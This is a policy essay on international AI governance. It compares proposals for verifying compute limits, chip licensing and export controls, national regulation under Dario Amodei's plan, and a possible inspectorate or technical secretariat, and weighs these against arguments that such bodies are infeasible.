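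Chips could also report on their own use, but rivals may not trust those reports. A Chinese inspector would have reason to doubt an American chip's report about an American company. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints, short codes calculated from data, for everything that enters or leaves a cluster of chips. This method does not require a processor that both sides trust.

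All such methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training runs for new methods and check training data for forbidden improvements, but concedes that inspectors could not rule out research in a secret data centre.

Governments could test verification methods on existing export controls before a larger agreement depends on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways for the United States to check that exported chips are still with the buyer. An auditor can visit, direct a live video tour, or ask the buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip, which a buyer who had secretly resold it could not do. But China regards the controls as hostile, so methods that the United States developed to enforce them might make a poor start to a joint system.

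### Who would do the inspecting?

Even inspections do not always need an organisation. Under SALT I and later New START, Washington and Moscow checked each other and took disputes to a two-party commission. If the United States and China agreed on a ceiling, their own inspectors could do the same.

Other countries would then have to rely on what the United States and China told them, because most have no good satellites and too few experts to inspect hundreds of data centres. If they had joined the agreement, or given something up because of it, they would want findings from a third party. A shared inspectorate would provide the centralisation and independence that Abbott and Snidal describe, since it would spread the cost of expertise and have some distance from each government.

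An independent inspection team might also learn less than a rival's inspectors would. It could study a company's records and report only whether the company had kept to the ceiling. But governments have reason to doubt that inspectors would keep to such limits. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

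Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the inspections, what would trigger a response to a violation and how the parties would settle disputes. The parties would have to decide these matters even with better cameras and sensors. Inspectors would also have to report violations before training finishes, because a later report, even an accurate one, will not deter a government that expects a lasting lead.

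### Certifying countries and controlling chips

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national regulators, and the United States stops foreign airlines from adding American routes if their home country's oversight falls short of the organisation's standards.

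This design needs few international inspectors and lets each government keep its companies' secrets within the country. But it relies on national regulators to be strict with their own companies. An auditor could confirm that a regulator had the right laws and enough staff, and still miss a training run that the regulator had chosen to overlook.

Belfield suggests going further by creating an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor safety, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Belfield would build it gradually, starting with joint tests by the national institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

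The nuclear comparison has political appeal. In September, Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported a call for such regulation. Belfield points out that chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each good that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

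AI differs from the nuclear case in two important ways. First, a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied almost instantly by anyone who obtains it, so counting chips does not account for the models they have already produced. Second, the IAEA has never had to restrain its strongest members. The treaty behind its work obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that closely followed these rules could not require inspections in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

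Access to chips is also a weak incentive for the United States and China. The United States controls much of the supply and would lose little by staying outside. China cannot freely buy the best American chips now, so the offer would attract it only if Washington relaxed its controls in return. The incentive would work best on countries that want to build large data centres but cannot make the chips themselves. It could stop them from becoming havens for careless developers, which would be worthwhile even without a deal between the two leaders.

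### A compute pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would make forbidden training physically difficult. Governments would limit chip production and exports, keep a worldwide register of chips and require sellers to identify their customers. The chips would also have built-in restrictions. Under "offline licensing", for instance, a chip would stop working after a certain amount of use unless it received a new licence. Another restriction would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody could connect thousands of them for a large training run.

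An expert panel would lower the ceiling as training methods improved. To decide when, it could watch for models that matched an earlier model's performance with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume governments are willing to adopt the scheme, and acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready. Chips already in use would lack the new restrictions unless their makers could add them later.

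Of these proposals, the licensing system offers the strongest reason for having an independent body. If the United States issued the licences, it could switch off data centres in China, and no Chinese government would accept that. A neutral body could issue them instead. Two governments might manage without one if both had to approve each licence, but either could then stop the other's chips by withholding approval. They would still need a rule for that case and someone to apply it.

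### Amodei's plan for national law

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to begin with American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely.

The rules described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) would require developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use, under a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Every frontier company would have to admit resident evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee.

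The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One way would be to make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model, and it postponed training its next one from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

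Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. A national law solves that problem within one country but not between countries. For that, Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while denying it chips, chip-making equipment, remote access to data centres and stolen model weights. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, three would use up a nine-month lead. Strict export controls are meant to preserve that lead.

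This is hard to combine with Belfield's plan, at least for China, because Washington cannot offer chips as a reward for accepting safeguards while promising to withhold them regardless. Amodei's approach requires less diplomacy and could begin sooner, but it gives Beijing little reason to slow down. It would also leave foreign governments relying on American regulators' reports about American companies.

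The plan may not become law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a political scientist Stanton interviewed expected Trump to veto any AI regulation they passed. If the plan did pass, an international agreement could build on the resident evaluators, because a government cannot promise a rival that its companies will wait 90 days unless it can tell whether they do.

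### Slow rules, rival blocs and closed doors

Critics of a formal body can argue first that it would probably take too long to set up. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, and it took effect only in 1997. AI developers release new models every few months, so a detailed treaty could be out of date before inspections began.

Governments can reduce this problem by fixing the principles in a treaty and letting a smaller group adjust the details. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, members can tighten existing controls without a new round of ratification if two-thirds of those voting agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds even those who voted against it. A panel could adjust a cap on AI training in the same way, though the United States and China would probably each insist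 on a veto.

A body's rules may also favour whoever dominates it. China has its organisation in Shanghai, and the testing network consists largely of American allies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based body with some foreign contributors, proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as a barrier to cooperation. Belfield and Amodei both rely on these controls. A UN body would include both blocs, but most of its members would care more about access to AI than about limits on it, and they might give up limits in exchange for access. Restricting the body's mandate to measurement would give the blocs less to fight over.

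States may refuse to let inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. But states do accept a good deal of routine inspection under the convention. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and they watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical weapons. Both governments had already decided that they could do without those weapons, whereas neither the United States nor China has decided that about frontier AI.

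### Do the major powers want anything from each other?

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks no major AI power has much reason to accept terms that the others could live with, so advocates of international bodies are wrong to look for a design that would satisfy everyone. The United States can regulate its companies under its own law and needs little from other countries on AI. Verification would require the United States and China to expose secrets that they increasingly regard as strategic, and might reveal Chinese chip smuggling. Smaller countries have little leverage, and Washington and Beijing may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

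Leicht also doubts that any bargain could survive the negotiations. The EU began its AI Act as technical regulation of products. Once national leaders came to see AI as economically important, they reopened earlier compromises and the law nearly failed. A treaty would take years, during which governments might change their minds about AI several times.

He expects agreements to come after a shock instead, such as a major cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. They would be narrow, and leaders would settle them in a hurry. He advises preparing simple proposals that a crisis meeting could adopt in parts, and making sure beforehand that likely mediators understand AI. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford the race, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

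Leicht's claim that Washington wanted nothing from others on AI now looks too strong, because the United States and China opened their AI dialogue and incident channel in 2026, after he wrote. But neither government had to admit an inspector or reveal a secret to set up the channel, so his argument about what governments would have to give up for verification still stands.

His examples support standing bodies more than he acknowledges. The negotiators of the Iran agreement could rely on the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors, equipment and decades of experience in Iran. Creating such an agency during a crisis would have taken years. Countries also agreed on the notification convention quickly after Chernobyl, in part because the IAEA could host the talks and pass on the warnings. The naval treaty worked tolerably well for a time without an inspectorate because battleships are hard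 to hide. But navies turned to heavy cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Developers facing a ceiling on computing power would likewise put more effort into training methods that need less of it.

Leicht is probably right that a comprehensive treaty is out of reach for now. But if agreements come suddenly, governments will need tested ways of checking them, and those take longer to develop than a crisis lasts.

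### A small technical secretariat

A technical secretariat with no enforcement power would be an option between the summits and a full inspectorate. It could keep the common definitions and test methods up to date, maintain a contact list and pass on incident reports. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, it would provide centralisation but very little independence.

A formal organisation need not start with a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that informal bodies give states a low-risk place to find solutions that a formal organisation can carry out later. They also say that states choose informal bodies when they want weaker enforcement, so a government might support a secretariat because the secretariat could not enforce anything. Weak enforcement matters more for limits on training than for test methods, which need little enforcement.

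The secretariat could also organise trials of verification methods. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, and Bucknall and colleagues note that this Joint Verification Experiment helped later progress on arms control. In an AI version, one team might hide a training run among ordinary work in a purpose-built data centre while the other team tried to find it. Neither government would have to open a real site, and both would learn how often the detection method failed.

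Even a secretariat would be difficult to set up. The United States would not want it in Shanghai, and China might object to one that grew out of a network it had not joined. It would also be hard to recruit staff with enough technical skill to keep up with the AI companies, which pay far more than international bodies do. If one government accused the other of secretly training a forbidden model, the secretariat could arrange a meeting but not send inspectors.
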